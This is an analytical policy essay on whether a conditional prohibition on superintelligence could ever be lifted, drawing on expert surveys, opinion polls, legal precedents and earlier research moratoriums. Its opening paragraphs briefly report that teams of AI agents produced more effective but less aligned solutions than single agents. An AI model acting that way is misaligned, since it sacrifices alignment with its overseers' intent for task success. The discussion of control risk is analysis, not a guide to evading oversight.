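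All these results come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so independent replication would help. They also concern problems that somebody already knew how to measure. Anthropic says it chose the weak-teacher problem because it has a single objective score, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. It expects the bottleneck to move from having ideas to checking them, and warns that AI systems might eventually produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify. Solutions of that kind would do little to satisfy a condition that requires human scientists to agree.

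Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because its harder failures take days of running to observe. A halt would remove that worry, since the agents could take as long as they needed. But it would worsen another, that some failures have no test because they first appear in the most advanced models or are too minor to notice in weaker ones. If nobody trains more advanced models, nobody will see those failures, and the agents will have nothing to work on.

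Researchers can find some unknown failures without building a new model, though. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. During a halt, researchers could look for more failures like this by putting existing models into new situations. They would learn more about how alignment fails, but they couldn't tell whether superintelligence would fail in a way that no combination of weaker models does.

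## Could scientific consensus and public support be established?

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would require "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" before anyone lifted the prohibition, however much researchers learned during a halt. FLI did not specify which scientists would have to agree, or how many.

The statement has collected 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. But a list of supporters can't show what share of scientists agree, because it leaves out everyone who declined to sign or never saw the statement.

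### Whose consensus?

Whether there is a scientific consensus would depend on which AI researchers were asked. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Someone who expects gradual progress has more reason to think engineers will notice problems in time, so the two groups might draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

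Company researchers know the newest systems best, but their employers would profit from reopening. In an interview for a series about AI company staff, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Specialists in AI risk are another option. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a panel of 272 experts, nearly all with at least two years' experience in such work. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies, about 4% of those with a listed employer. About 79% of those with a listed region came from North America or Europe and 8% from Asia. A consensus of this panel would be weak evidence of opinion in China, whose consent MIRI's proposed agreement depends on. People who choose to study AI risk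 are probably more worried than average, and people who join AI companies are probably less worried, but leaving out both groups would remove many of the people who understand the problem best.

National security experts could reasonably be counted too, since they study what governments do with powerful technologies. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), an FLI-supported survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that most of the security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

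### What scientists would have to predict

Because the statement says "will be" rather than "can be", scientists would have to judge the developers as well as the method. Suppose a scientist is 95% sure that a method works if developers follow it, and 80% sure that they will follow it. Her probability that the project will go safely is

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

She could reasonably join a consensus about "can" and stay out of one about "will".

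The number of developers also matters, because lifting a general prohibition would let anyone build superintelligence. If *k* developers each succeed safely with probability *q*, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is *q*^*k*. With ten developers and a 99% chance of success for each, that is 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90, which leaves about a one in ten chance that at least one fails. A consensus about a single monitored project would therefore not apply to an open market, and scientists would need to know who would be allowed to build, and under what supervision, before they could judge whether it would be safe.

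Computer scientists also have no expertise in whether companies obey rules or governments enforce them. A serious answer about "will" would need people who study regulation, organisations and international relations. A legislature might do better to ask scientists whether a safe method exists and have another body judge whether the builders can be trusted to use it.

### How far researchers disagree now

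AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, announced the newest large survey of them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, long before the hacking incidents of summer 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

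Researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. On the general version of the question, the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

They disagreed just as much about how fast AI should progress. Respondents chose which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, they were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that rivals would race ahead. Even so, only 34% chose a slower rate in the 2024 round, while 29% chose the current speed and 34% a faster one.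 The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% between the two rounds.

Other surveys give a different impression, partly because their questions differ. *Visions, values, voices*, University College London's summer 2024 survey, drew more than 4,200 responses. According to Portfolio, only 3% of researchers in a survey of that size named existential risk as their main worry when they could answer in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concluded from the London survey that researchers mostly weren't concerned about it. But a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance could still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

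In a smaller, more recent survey, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Of those surveyed, 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, while 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. Some researchers evidently disagree about what "superintelligence" means, which would make it hard for them to agree that it was safe.

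None of these surveys contains FLI's question. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in an earlier AI Impacts survey, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that its questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction or what the hypothetical AI could do. A survey used to decide whether to lift a prohibition would need much more specific questions, covering the type of system, the safety method and who would be allowed to build it.

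### Two-thirds, 90% or 97%?

The AI Impacts figures show how much depends on the meaning of "broad". A rough test is to count researchers as agreeing that AI is safe if they put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe below some limit. The table uses limits of 10% and 25%.

| Limit on the chance of catastrophe | Researchers below the limit | Consensus at 66%? | Consensus at 90%? | Consensus at 97%? |
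|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | No | No | No |
| 25% | 74% | Yes | No | No |

Consensus exists only under the loosest definition, and hardly anyone would call a technology safe if it had a 24% chance of ending civilisation. Whether there is consensus also depends as much on the question asked as on the threshold. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents in the 2023 round thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. That share would also pass a two-thirds test, although between 38% and 51% of respondents in the same round, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

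A high threshold gives small groups a veto. Among 1,489 researchers, 507 dissenters could block a 66% consensus, 149 could block a 90% consensus, and 45 could block a 97% consensus. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If the same share of the 1,489 had that interest, about 153 people, and all of them objected, they could block a 90% consensus. That might be good, since they may know the most about the subject, but it would mean that unanimous agreement among the other researchers was not enough.

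Low survey response rates matter less if reopening requires 66% agreement than if it requires 97%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think that worried people didn't badly distort the 2023 results. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and people who had barely thought about the issue gave the same median probability of extinction as everyone else. But suppose that 3% of all researchers object to reopening and that objectors are twice as likely to reply to a survey. They would then make up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.97) ≈ 5.8% of the replies, and the survey would show 94% agreement when the true figure was 97%.

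AI Impacts defends the surveys by arguing that even unreliable guesses about the future are useful, because they disprove the claim that nobody in the field is worried. This is a good defence, but it also suggests the surveys are better at showing that a consensus is missing than at establishing one.

### How climate scientists do it

The 97% figure comes from climate science. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of almost 12,000 climate papers. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans were causing global warming. Of the rest, 97% agreed that humans were causing it.

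The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988, doesn't count papers or poll scientists. It assesses what the published research supports, in roughly these steps:

1. Governments agree on the outline of a report. They and observer organisations nominate experts, and the panel's elected scientific leadership chooses the authors.
2. The authors write a draft based on the published literature, and outside experts review it.
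3. The authors revise the draft, and both experts and governments review the new version. The authors must respond to every comment, and review editors check that they have done so.
4. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to make sure that it stays consistent with the full report.

For the physical science report published in 2021, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments. They also state how sure they are, calling a finding "likely" if they give it a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" if at least 90%. These percentages measure the probability that a finding is true, not the share of scientists who accept it. If every scientist agreed that superintelligence had a 90% chance of being safe, that consensus would be a strong reason not to build it.

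The IPCC can assess technologies that nobody has used on a large scale. It has reviewed proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, using climate models and evidence from volcanic eruptions, which have a similar effect. For superintelligence, the closest available evidence comes from weaker AI systems, and researchers disagree about how similar a superintelligence would be to them. An AI panel could still agree on conditional findings, such as that a particular control method works if a system has certain properties.

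The *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international group of experts, is probably the nearest existing equivalent for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes disagreement over whether AI will dramatically speed up its own development. In a pilot study it cites, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that, in the next few years, six years' worth of progress would happen in two. Superforecasters, generalists with good forecasting records, gave 8%. Reports like this can help a judge by establishing which questions are still open, but that doesn't meet the reopening condition.

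Scientific consensus on human-caused warming took a long time to form, even with thermometers and decades of data. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC didn't expect anyone to detect the effect of extra greenhouse gases unequivocally for at least a decade. It called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. A slow assessment would do less harm during a prohibition than during a race, since the AI systems being assessed wouldn't change every few months, but people who expect a short halt should not count on this process.

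The IPCC also leaves it to governments to decide how much warming is acceptable. Similarly, an AI panel could estimate the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence, but scientists have no special authority to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough. FLI's condition combines the two questions, because agreeing that something will be done "safely" requires deciding how much risk to accept.

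### What the polls measure

The statement's other condition is "strong public buy-in". FLI released a national US poll alongside the statement. According to Hardin's press release, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development", and 73% supported robust regulation. The press release doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions.

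The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the same poll differently in its newsletter, writing that about two in three adults didn't want superintelligence created, "at least until it is proven safe and controllable". Proof is a higher standard than scientific agreement, and "at least" suggests that the 64% might include people who would never want it built. Max Tegmark made a stronger claim in the press release, saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow from 5% support for the status quo, since the other 95% could include people who were unsure or wanted a race with some rules.

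Independent pollsters found similar unease in September 2026, but asked about the pace of AI in general:

- Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online, as reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Slowing AI development would be a good thing according to 55% and a bad thing according to 13%, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer.
- Politico and the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue, and 22% didn't know.
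- The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

One 64% figure measures the belief that AI is moving too fast and the other measures support for a conditional ban on superintelligence, so the match is a coincidence. Results also depend on a poll's wording and how it treats undecided people. In the Politico poll, support for a pause falls just short of a majority among all respondents but reaches 61% among those who gave an opinion.

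None of the polls measures public support for *ending* a prohibition. FLI's 64% may be a hopeful sign for people who want to reopen development, because someone who wants to wait for scientific agreement might well support going ahead once it exists. If most of the 64% would do so, scientific consensus would largely secure public support as well. Pollsters could test this now by asking people what they would want if most scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

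Distrust of AI companies could still be an obstacle. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and many doubted that they could regulate themselves.

### Polls, legislatures and referendums

FLI didn't specify how to measure buy-in or what would make it strong. An opinion poll is the cheapest option, and pollsters could repeat it every few months to check whether support lasted. But people often answer polls about subjects they have hardly considered, and nobody holds them responsible for the result. All three independent polls also took place in a month when a researcher had publicly quit Anthropic over the risk of extinction and company leaders were calling for a slowdown, which might have affected the answers.

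Legislators can hear evidence, negotiate conditions and lose their seats if voters dislike the outcome. Unlike a poll, a vote in Congress would also have legal force. But it might not show much public support, since Congress could lawfully reopen development even if most people opposed it. According to the Los Angeles Times, few Americans think either main party has an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapprove of President Trump's performance on it.

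A referendum would give every voter a direct say, though the United States has no procedure for holding one nationally. Austria used one in 1978 to decide whether to start up a nuclear power station it had already built at Zwentendorf. Of those who voted, 50.5% were against, and the plant never opened. The result was legally clear, but a majority that small would be hard to call "strong" support for either side.

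All these methods also usually cover only one country. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and a superintelligence that escaped control in the United States would endanger everyone else too. If buy-in has to come from everyone at risk, a vote in one country cannot provide it.

### Would any technology have passed?

One commenter on thezvi's post doubted that any technology had ever met the two conditions, citing the moral panics that new inventions cause. Those panics are weak evidence, since some people can panic about an invention while most people want it. The public showed plenty of support for televisions and cellphones by buying them.

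The objection is stronger as a point about timing. People bought those things after seeing what they did. A 1950 poll about cellphones would have measured little more than what people imagined, and a majority might have rejected something that nearly everyone now uses. A prohibition on development keeps people from getting the experience they usually base such decisions on.

The usual reply is that consent matters more when people can't opt out. People can refuse a new medicine they distrust, but they can't opt out of human extinction. Anthony Aguirre complained about AI companies in FLI's press release, saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

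Taken strictly, this reply demands too much, because real consent would have to come from every person at risk, and no vote could achieve that. Waiting also harms people who never agreed to it. If superintelligence would cure diseases sooner, some patients will die because of the delay. FLI answers that narrower, controllable AI tools can provide medical and other benefits in the meantime. If that is right, the delay does less harm, though it may still do some.

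For now the reply seems stronger than the objection. A society that waits too long can still change its mind, but it couldn't undo a permanent loss of control over a superintelligence. Half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey put the chance of a disaster on that scale at 10% or more. This is a good argument for leaving the decision to an accountable public body rather than a company, but it doesn't show that 64% support would be enough or that 51% would be too little.

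The argument also gets weaker as the risk falls. If scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, the remaining danger might be no greater than that of other technologies that governments allow without a vote. People could still object for other reasons. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers, about as many as want it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and a scientific consensus on safety would not reassure him about that.

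## When does a pause become a permanent ban in practice?

Scientific consensus and public support could both take decades to form, or might never form. A halt that depends on them could be a long pause or a ban that nobody openly chose, and people might not be able to tell which for many years. Asking why the halt hasn't ended helps distinguish the two.

### Three ways a halt can fail to end

The condition may be *unattainable*. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, no research will produce the proof of control he asks for.

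The condition may be attainable, but the halt *blocks* the work needed to meet it, as the circularity objection claims.

A pause can also outlast an attainable reopening condition, even one that researchers may already have met, if nobody has a duty to check. FLI's 2025 statement sets no date for examining the evidence. Some people might also want the halt to continue. Finke warns that an actor could spend resources on keeping an agreement in force after safe development had become possible. If the condition were an absence of AI-related incidents, someone could cause incidents on purpose. If it required a certain state to join a global AI project, that state could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

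A halt is logically permanent only if its reopening condition cannot be met. If the halt blocks research needed to meet the condition, governments could exempt some experiments, and if no one is checking whether the condition has been met, they could order a review. Neither step would lower the safety standard. If the condition is unattainable, governments can end the halt only by dropping or weakening that condition.

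Critics predict a permanent ban for different reasons. The commenter on thezvi's post seems to have thought FLI's conditions could not be met, while Ball mainly complained to Tegmark that research would be blocked. An exemption for experiments would partly address Ball's complaint but not the commenter's.

A pause can end even if its reopening condition is unattainable, because officials may wrongly declare the condition met, by mistake or under pressure. If the chance of this is 2% each year, the chance that it happens within 20 years is 1 − 0.98^20, or about one in three.

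### How long could an attainable condition take?

A simple model treats meeting the condition as an event with a constant chance *h* per year. The probability that the halt still stands after *T* years is then e^(−*hT*), and the probability that it has ended is

1 − e^(−*hT*).

The average wait is 1/*h* years. The table assumes that somebody checks the condition continuously and ends the halt as soon as it holds.

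| Chance per year (*h*) | Average wait | Ended within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 39% | 86% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 22% | 63% | 92% |
| 0.005 | 200 years | 2% | 10% | 22% |

Every halt in the table would end eventually, but a middle-aged person would probably not live to see the one in the last row end. Whether that halt has a "realistic prospect" of ending depends on how far ahead one looks. If a de facto ban is a halt with less than a 10% chance of ending within 20 years, this one barely qualifies, since its unrounded chance is 9.5%. It would not qualify if the period were 50 years. People who choose different periods could therefore agree about the science and still disagree about whether to call the halt a ban.

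A constant *h* is unrealistic. Researchers might spend ten years developing basic tools, with very little chance of success in that time, and then make rapid progress. More funding should raise *h*, and a halt that blocks important experiments would lower it, perhaps to zero.

Periodic reviews usually add only a little delay. If officials review the evidence every three years and researchers meet the condition at a random time between reviews, the halt lasts an extra year and a half on average, which is minor compared with an average wait of 20 years. If nobody has to review the evidence, the extra delay has no limit.

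### What does an unmet condition tell us?

The model so far assumes that the condition is attainable. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that it is unattainable, and that otherwise *h* is 0.1. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example about advocates. The probability that the halt still stands after 20 years is

0.3 + 0.7 × e^(−0.1 × 20) = 0.3 + 0.095 ≈ 0.39.

The 0.3 is included because an unattainable condition will certainly stay unmet. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the condition is unattainable, given that nobody has met it, is now 0.3 / 0.395 ≈ 0.76.

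| Years without success | Chance that the halt lasts this long | Chance that the condition is unattainable, if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 5 | 72% | 41% |
| 10 | 56% | 54% |
| 20 | 39% | 76% |
| 40 | 31% | 96% |

Under these assumptions, a halt that has lasted a long time is more likely to continue than a new one. The chance of success in the coming year starts at about 7% and falls to about 2.4% after 20 years. It falls because observers become less confident that there is anything to find, even if the research has become no harder.

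Twenty years of failure to solve alignment is strong evidence that the problem is unsolvable only if a solvable problem would probably have been solved by then. Suppose the initial probability that it is unsolvable is 30%, and that a solvable problem would have a 1% chance of being solved each year, and so take a century on average. After 20 years of failure, the probability that it is unsolvable would rise to just 34%. PauseAI could therefore wait a long time without learning whether its rule for an unsolvable alignment problem applied.

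If the pause blocks all the relevant experiments, or if no one checks the results, a reopening condition will stay unmet whether or not it is attainable. A critic who cites an unmet condition as evidence that safe AI is impossible should therefore first show that people were able to work on the problem and that someone was available to check their results.

### The Lake Tahoe moratorium

Courts have had to decide how much it matters that a halt is called temporary. The legal rules below concern land and food, not AI, but they show some of the ways to decide this.

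Runoff from new buildings and roads was carrying nutrients into Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, and making the water less clear. In August 1981 the regional planning agency stopped nearly all construction on the most sensitive land until it had adopted a permanent plan. It missed its deadline, imposed a second moratorium for 90 days, and then renewed it. The two moratoriums lasted 32 months in total. Landowners sued, arguing that the government must compensate owners whenever it deprives them of all economic use of their land, even temporarily.

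In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3, holding that the moratoria did not automatically count as a taking of property. Whether the government owes compensation for a temporary halt depends on the circumstances, and the length of the halt is one important factor. The majority conceded that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism" but refused to make one year the limit, partly because officials who had to pay for delays might rush their planning. It left fixed limits to state legislatures, some of which had already set them, including six months in Colorado and three years in Michigan.

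The majority also reasoned that land will regain its value as soon as a temporary prohibition ends. This assumes that the prohibition will end, which is what people dispute when they call a halt a de facto ban.

At Tahoe, the landowners still couldn't build after the moratoria ended. The agency adopted its plan in April 1984, but California sued the same day because it thought the plan was too weak, and a court blocked the plan. The revised 1987 plan also prohibited new construction on sensitive land. In the Ninth Circuit's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2000), dissenting judges wrote that the prohibitions "continue to this day".

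The majority considered only the first 32 months, but Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, counted nearly six years. He pointed out that the Court had required compensation in an earlier case for a "permanent" prohibition that lasted less than two years. He called the distinction between temporary and permanent "tenuous". According to a *Case comment* on the ruling, he also reasoned that governments can extend temporary moratoria and repeal permanent bans.

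Rehnquist was right that neither label guarantees how long a halt will last. But the Court had reason to avoid a strict rule, because the agency had been working in good faith on a difficult plan. The Court didn't decide when a series of extensions amounts to a permanent ban. The owners had raised that question in their petition, but the Court had not agreed to hear it.

The more useful lesson for anyone writing a reopening condition is that the agency met its own condition, which required a plan but didn't require that the plan let people build. Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced AI has the same feature, because the new regulator's rules could be strict enough to prevent most of the work the pause had stopped.

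### A duty to review, and a duty to decide

International trade law focuses more on whether anyone is reviewing the restriction. The World Trade Organization (WTO) limits how far countries may restrict trade on health grounds. Article 5.7 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* lets a country adopt a provisional measure, such as a ban on importing a food, when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must also seek the information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

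A similar clause in an AI halt would help with both blocked research and conditions that nobody checks, because governments would have to seek evidence and look at whatever researchers found. But it would not force them to end a halt whose condition was unattainable. Article 5.7 requires a country to seek information, not to find it, and sets no maximum number of years. A government that kept looking honestly and finding nothing might be able to maintain a "provisional" measure for a very long time.

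Enforcement is another weakness. Lang (2008) notes that it is not entirely clear what happens if a country fails to seek information or carry out the review. One possibility is that the country loses the protection of Article 5.7 and has to justify its measure with a full risk assessment. A comparable rule for a halt on superintelligence would put pressure on governments to do the research, but it could also end the halt because officials had neglected the research, even though the danger had not decreased.

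In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the European Communities, now part of the European Union, had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The Europeans denied it, but a WTO panel found that they had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the official summary reproduced in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). "De facto" here means that nobody had formally adopted the halt; it does not mean that the halt was permanent. InforMEA, a United Nations information portal on environmental agreements, explains that a group of five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals through what they did or failed to do.

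The panel ruled that the moratorium had broken the duty to complete approval procedures "without undue delay", and it also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products in dispute. It did not find that the moratorium had broken the rules on scientific evidence and risk assessment, because it classed the moratorium as a decision to postpone decisions rather than as a health measure. The panel never ruled on whether the crops were safe.

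*WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007) explains that the reason for a delay mattered more than its length. A government could take as long as it reasonably needed to decide "with adequate confidence" whether a product met its requirements. An application for a genetically modified potato had been waiting for more than seven years, but the panel didn't think the complainants had shown that the delay was undue.

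The panel rejected two possible justifications for the general moratorium. To the argument that existing European law was inadequate and stricter rules on labelling and traceability were on the way, it answered that the new rules were not yet law and that officials could have attached similar conditions to individual approvals. To the argument that the science was still developing, it answered that governments may be cautious, but that without reasonable limits caution would "swallow the discipline", meaning a government could postpone every decision forever and still claim to be following the rules.

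Several member states had also banned crops that the European authorities had approved. They defended these bans as provisional measures, but the panel found enough evidence for a risk assessment, so Article 5.7 did not apply. Some scientific disagreement can therefore remain when the evidence is no longer legally "insufficient". FLI's condition is stricter because, under it, continuing disagreement is a reason to keep the prohibition even if an assessment is possible.

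A comparable rule for AI would require someone to examine the evidence, decide whether to lift the halt, and give reasons. A refusal would keep the halt in place, perhaps for decades, but scientists and other governments could challenge the reasons. FLI's statement doesn't require anyone to give reasons.

### What would it cost never to build it?

These rules limit how long officials can avoid a decision, but they don't address how bad it would be if superintelligence never arrived. Finke notes that broad restrictions on AI would give up potential benefits, and that this is why most proposed limits on its development are meant to be temporary.

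Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2023 that a pause meant to be short could become indefinite, and that an indefinite pause would be much worse. He reasoned that as chips and algorithms improved, more people would be able to build the forbidden systems, so governments would need increasingly intrusive worldwide controls to stop them. Barnett also emphasises that delay could deprive people alive now of longer and richer lives.

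The philosopher Nick Bostrom recently examined when it would be best to build superintelligence, mainly from the point of view of people now alive. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without a great advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die anyway, so a permanent ban doesn't keep them safe.

A simplified calculation shows the force of this. Take someone with 40 years left to live. Suppose superintelligence would kill her immediately with probability *p* and otherwise give her 400 years. Going ahead gives her a longer expected life than never going ahead if

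(1 − *p*) × 400 > 40,

which is true whenever *p* is below 90%. Few people would accept a 90% chance of immediate death, and the 400 years are invented, but even a much more cautious person might prefer some risk to a permanent ban.

The argument is much weaker against a pause that makes superintelligence safer. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, an assumption that strongly favors going ahead. If the risk of extinction is 20%, going ahead now saves an expected 80% of the people alive today. If waiting a year lowers the risk to 19%, it saves 0.9925 × 0.81 ≈ 80.4% of them, which is slightly better. Under these assumptions, waiting a year saves more people if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

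So even someone who counts only people alive today could support a pause of several years while safety research was going well. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best plan is to get to the brink of superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

People who care about the distant future have more reason than others to accept a long pause, and more reason to make sure that it can end. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so even a small reduction in risk could justify a very long delay, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003. But if superintelligence would greatly improve the lives of everyone born later, a permanent ban would deprive all of them of that benefit.

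Supporters of a conditional prohibition reply that it should last only as long as the danger does. Critics who predict that it will never end are usually predicting that nobody will ever show superintelligence to be safe. If that prediction is right, lifting the prohibition would mean taking the risk without knowing how to control it. Supporters can also object to the comparison with surgery, because nobody could opt out of the risk, including children who could expect another 80 years of life without superintelligence.

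Caution of this kind has some support in trade law. The WTO panel report on the European moratorium, *European Communities* (2006), quotes an earlier ruling that responsible governments "commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" when human health is at risk of irreversible harm. But the panel declined to decide whether precaution is a general principle of international law, and its ruling shows that a cautious government can still have to make a decision.

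The supporters' reply works only if the prohibition ends when the danger does. In practice it would last until people had enough evidence that the danger was gone, which might take much longer. Finke suggests that governments could in theory avoid this problem by restricting only systems with specified dangerous capabilities, such as replicating themselves without human help. They would not need to relax the limits later, because the limits would never have covered safer systems. But nobody yet knows how to define those capabilities in a way that developers can't get around. Like Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence, such a restriction would also cover capable systems that were reliably safe, so it too could outlast the danger.

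Better drafting also can't remove one disagreement. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that after 20 years of hard work by researchers, the probability that the condition is unattainable has risen to 76%. A supporter of the prohibition would see a strong reason to keep it, because superintelligence still looks uncontrollable. Someone who reasons as Bostrom does might see a reason to end it, because another year of waiting now seems unlikely to reduce the risk by even 0.6 percentage points. They could agree on every probability in the model and still disagree about whether to end the prohibition, because only the second would accept a 20% risk of extinction for the sake of people alive today.

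## What happened to earlier halts that had a reopening condition?

The models of how long a halt might last used invented numbers, because nobody has yet imposed a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. But governments and scientists have conditionally halted other activities. Five of these halts had written reopening conditions that can be compared with what happened next. They concerned whaling, nuclear power, a genetically modified vegetable and two kinds of biological experiment. Two ended within about three years, and the other three lasted at least 15 years.

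### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American researchers, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world not to start two types of experiment with it. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they didn't naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The researchers wanted everyone to wait "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

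This was an easy condition to meet. Read literally, it required only an attempt to evaluate the hazards, even a failed one, and "some resolution" would leave other questions open. The group admitted that evaluating the hazards would be difficult in theory and in practice, which may be why they asked for so little. They also called for an international conference early the next year, which set a rough date for revisiting the question.

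Nobody could force scientists to comply. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many protested, but all observed the moratorium.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. They concluded that a few experiments should still wait, but most could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this approach into official guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

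The halt therefore ended before anybody had shown that the experiments were safe. Graded rules replaced it, and NIH relaxed them over the next few years as researchers gained experience and the accidents people had feared did not happen. The guidelines have lasted nearly 50 years, with revisions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research".

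Berg's group were judging their own field, and they wanted its research to continue. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. Instead of relying on the scientists' judgment, it asked a panel of residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA, whether the work should be allowed. After months of hearings the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. The process was a workable test of public consent, at least for one city.

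### Gain-of-function research, 2014 and 2025

Gain-of-function research makes a virus or other pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, often to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects likely to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause would last until officials adopted a new policy through a "robust and broad deliberative process."

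Under the announced plan, a biosecurity advisory board would draft recommendations, the National Research Council would hold a conference to discuss them, and officials would then write the policy. The first two steps would take about six months and the last about three. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government also committed to declaring the pause over once it had adopted a policy.

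It did so in December 2017, after 38 months, more than four times its estimate. Agencies could then fund this kind of research again, after reviewing each proposal. As at Lake Tahoe, officials met the condition by writing a policy, and nobody had to show that the activity was safe. The government and its advisers controlled every step, and the estimate was still far too optimistic.

President Trump suspended funding again in May 2025, using a definition of "dangerous" research that covered any infectious agent or toxin. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), required the suspension to last "at least until the completion of the policy" that a White House office had 120 days to write. NIH refused new applications for such research from 7 May, two days after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to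 Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

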